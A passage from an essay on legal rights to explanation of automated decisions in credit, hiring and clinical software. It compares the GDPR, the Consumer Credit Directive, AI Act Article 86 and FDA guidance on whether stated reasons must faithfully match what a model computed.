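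Before this ruling, some national courts had accepted much less disclosure. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes a Dutch appeal court that required a company to disclose only the weights its system gave to factors across all cases. Such weights describe the model as a whole and may not explain an individual result. The Dutch approach would now be hard to reconcile with a person's right to know how a company used their data.

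### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right applies only if a decision is fully automated. In an earlier case, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice read this condition broadly and held that producing a score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By contrast, Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive lets consumers request an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer made the final decision. The explanation must be clear and comprehensible, and cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask for a review. Member states had to apply their national versions of these rules from 20 November 2026.

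Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision about them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers areas such as hiring and public benefits. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, and Górski concludes from this that it doesn't cover credit scoring.

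The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone the main requirements for this class of high-risk system to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements, so its practical status until then is debatable.

Its wording is also open to argument. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 500 CVs and a recruiter interviews the top ten. Telling a rejected applicant this would clearly explain the system's role, but not why the model ranked their CV 200th. Whether the employer must also explain the ranking depends on whether the reasons for it count as "main elements of the decision".

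### Software that advises clinicians

US law exempts some programs that advise clinicians from regulation as medical devices, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation and doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which patient data it needs, how its logic works and how they validated it. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the models that read brain scans and chest X-rays in the experiments would not qualify.

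Independent review means that a clinician compares the advice with the patient's record and with medical knowledge. The clinician doesn't need to see how much each input contributed, whether or not those figures are faithful to the model. If a program recommends a lower dose of insulin, the clinician can use the glucose readings and the treatment guideline to decide whether the dose is sensible. The guideline may support the dose even if the model based it on something else. This is reasonable protection against a bad dose, but it wouldn't reveal that the model was recommending good doses for a bad reason, and such a model might fail with the next patient.

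### Which rules require faithful reasons

The rules differ in how directly they require an explanation to match what the model computed.

| Rule | What the person must get | Whether the reasons must be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| US credit notices | Specific principal reasons | Yes, though lenders can choose among methods |
| GDPR, after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Yes, but with no set test |
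| Consumer Credit Directive | A clear explanation of the logic, risks and effects of the processing | Implied by "logic", but not spelled out |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| US exemption for clinical software | Enough information to review the basis of the advice | No, if the clinician can assess the advice independently |

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, interpret Article 86 more strictly than its wording alone suggests. On their reading, an explanation must include every factor that influenced the decision and no others. It must also be stable and short, but it needn't cover the model's full rationale. These requirements can conflict, because if twelve factors influenced a decision, a short explanation has to leave some of them out.

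They then rated ten explanation methods against these requirements, and SHAP came first for Article 86, with full marks for faithfulness. The researchers started with estimates from ChatGPT and revised them using published studies, and they say the scores don't prove compliance. The full marks also seem to conflict with the hiring example, in which the original version of SHAP gave half the credit to an input the model never used. The rating is for exact values and doesn't show whether a company's own settings are suitable.

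*Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) argues that current rules don't define what counts as a sufficient explanation or how anyone can verify that it is faithful. Since several methods and baselines can give plausible answers, a lender could choose the one that puts the blame on the borrower or makes a sensitive input look unimportant. The two notices for the applicant with a score of 56 show that a lender could do this without printing any false numbers.

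Bauer and colleagues propose accredited intermediaries that would examine lenders' models in confidence. Each would write one report for the consumer, giving each input's contribution, realistic counterfactuals and the limits of both, and another for the regulator on the model as a whole. An intermediary could not certify explanations for a lender it also advised on model design. The proposal would stop lenders from choosing a flattering method only if the regulator also standardised the baseline. Otherwise the intermediary, which also depends on lenders for its fees, would have the same freedom to choose.

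They also identify a legal obstacle that few technical papers mention. The baseline usually consists of past applicants' records, and data protection law restricts the use of personal data for new purposes, so a lender may be unsure whether it can use those records to explain someone else's refusal. Regulators could settle this by stating clearly that it can.

An existing regulator with access to a lender's archived model could run a basic check. It could take 1,000 refusals, change the factors named in each notice to the values of an applicant who narrowly passed, and count how many decisions reverse. It could then restore those factors and change others that the notices never mention, such as the postcode. If changing the named factors rarely reversed a refusal and changing the postcode often did, the regulator would have good grounds to investigate the notices. A low reversal rate alone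 would not prove the notices wrong, because some refusals have several causes, each sufficient on its own.

### Justification instead of explanation

Górski doubts that better feature contributions would help consumers much. Górski argues that methods like SHAP serve developers, who use them to find faults, and that lawyers shown text with the influential passages highlighted were unsure how to interpret it. When a lender sends such output to an applicant, Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction" because the lender formally complies with the law but the applicant learns nothing useful.

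The alternative is a justification, which sets out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the decision. Górski compares this with a court. A judge has to give reasons that others can examine, but isn't expected to report what happened in their brain or mind during the hearing. A court that relies on an expert can't just say that the expert decided, and on this view a bank shouldn't be able to defend a decision just by pointing to a credit score. Górski reads the right to explanation as covering a legal justification as well as a technical account.

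The argument is convincing about what applicants need. They can't learn from a list of contributions why late payments are a fair reason to refuse a loan, or which policy the lender applied. But people accept a judge's written reasons partly because they can't rerun the judge with one fact changed. Being able to rerun a model this way weakens the comparison with judges, and leaves much less excuse for accepting reasons that had nothing to do with the result.

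A justification on its own can also hide how a decision was made. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court allowed the use of COMPAS in sentencing although its formula was secret, and Górski notes that the decision had a separate rationale. If the score swayed the judge, that rationale wouldn't show it. A lender that scores people by postcode but prints sentences about late payments could likewise produce a good justification for every refusal. Górski is working on systems in which a language model writes the justification, supported by a layer of expert rules. Those systems would also need a rule that the text may cite only factors that affected the applicant's own result.

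In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the federation of European consumer groups, argues for a strong right to explanation, calling it the minimum that people need to detect mistakes, identify unfair practices and seek redress. All three uses depend on the explanation matching what the model computed, because someone who gets a false reason will check the wrong record and complain about the wrong thing.

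BEUC asks the EU to issue guidance on how Article 86 fits with other laws and to encourage companies to explain decisions without waiting for a request. That would help people who don't know a model was involved and so wouldn't ask. BEUC also wants a two-step enforcement process that links the right to an explanation with the right to complain. This could give companies a reason to check their explanations before sending them. If a loan applicant showed that a stated reason was false, the authority could make the lender rerun the decision and explain the difference.
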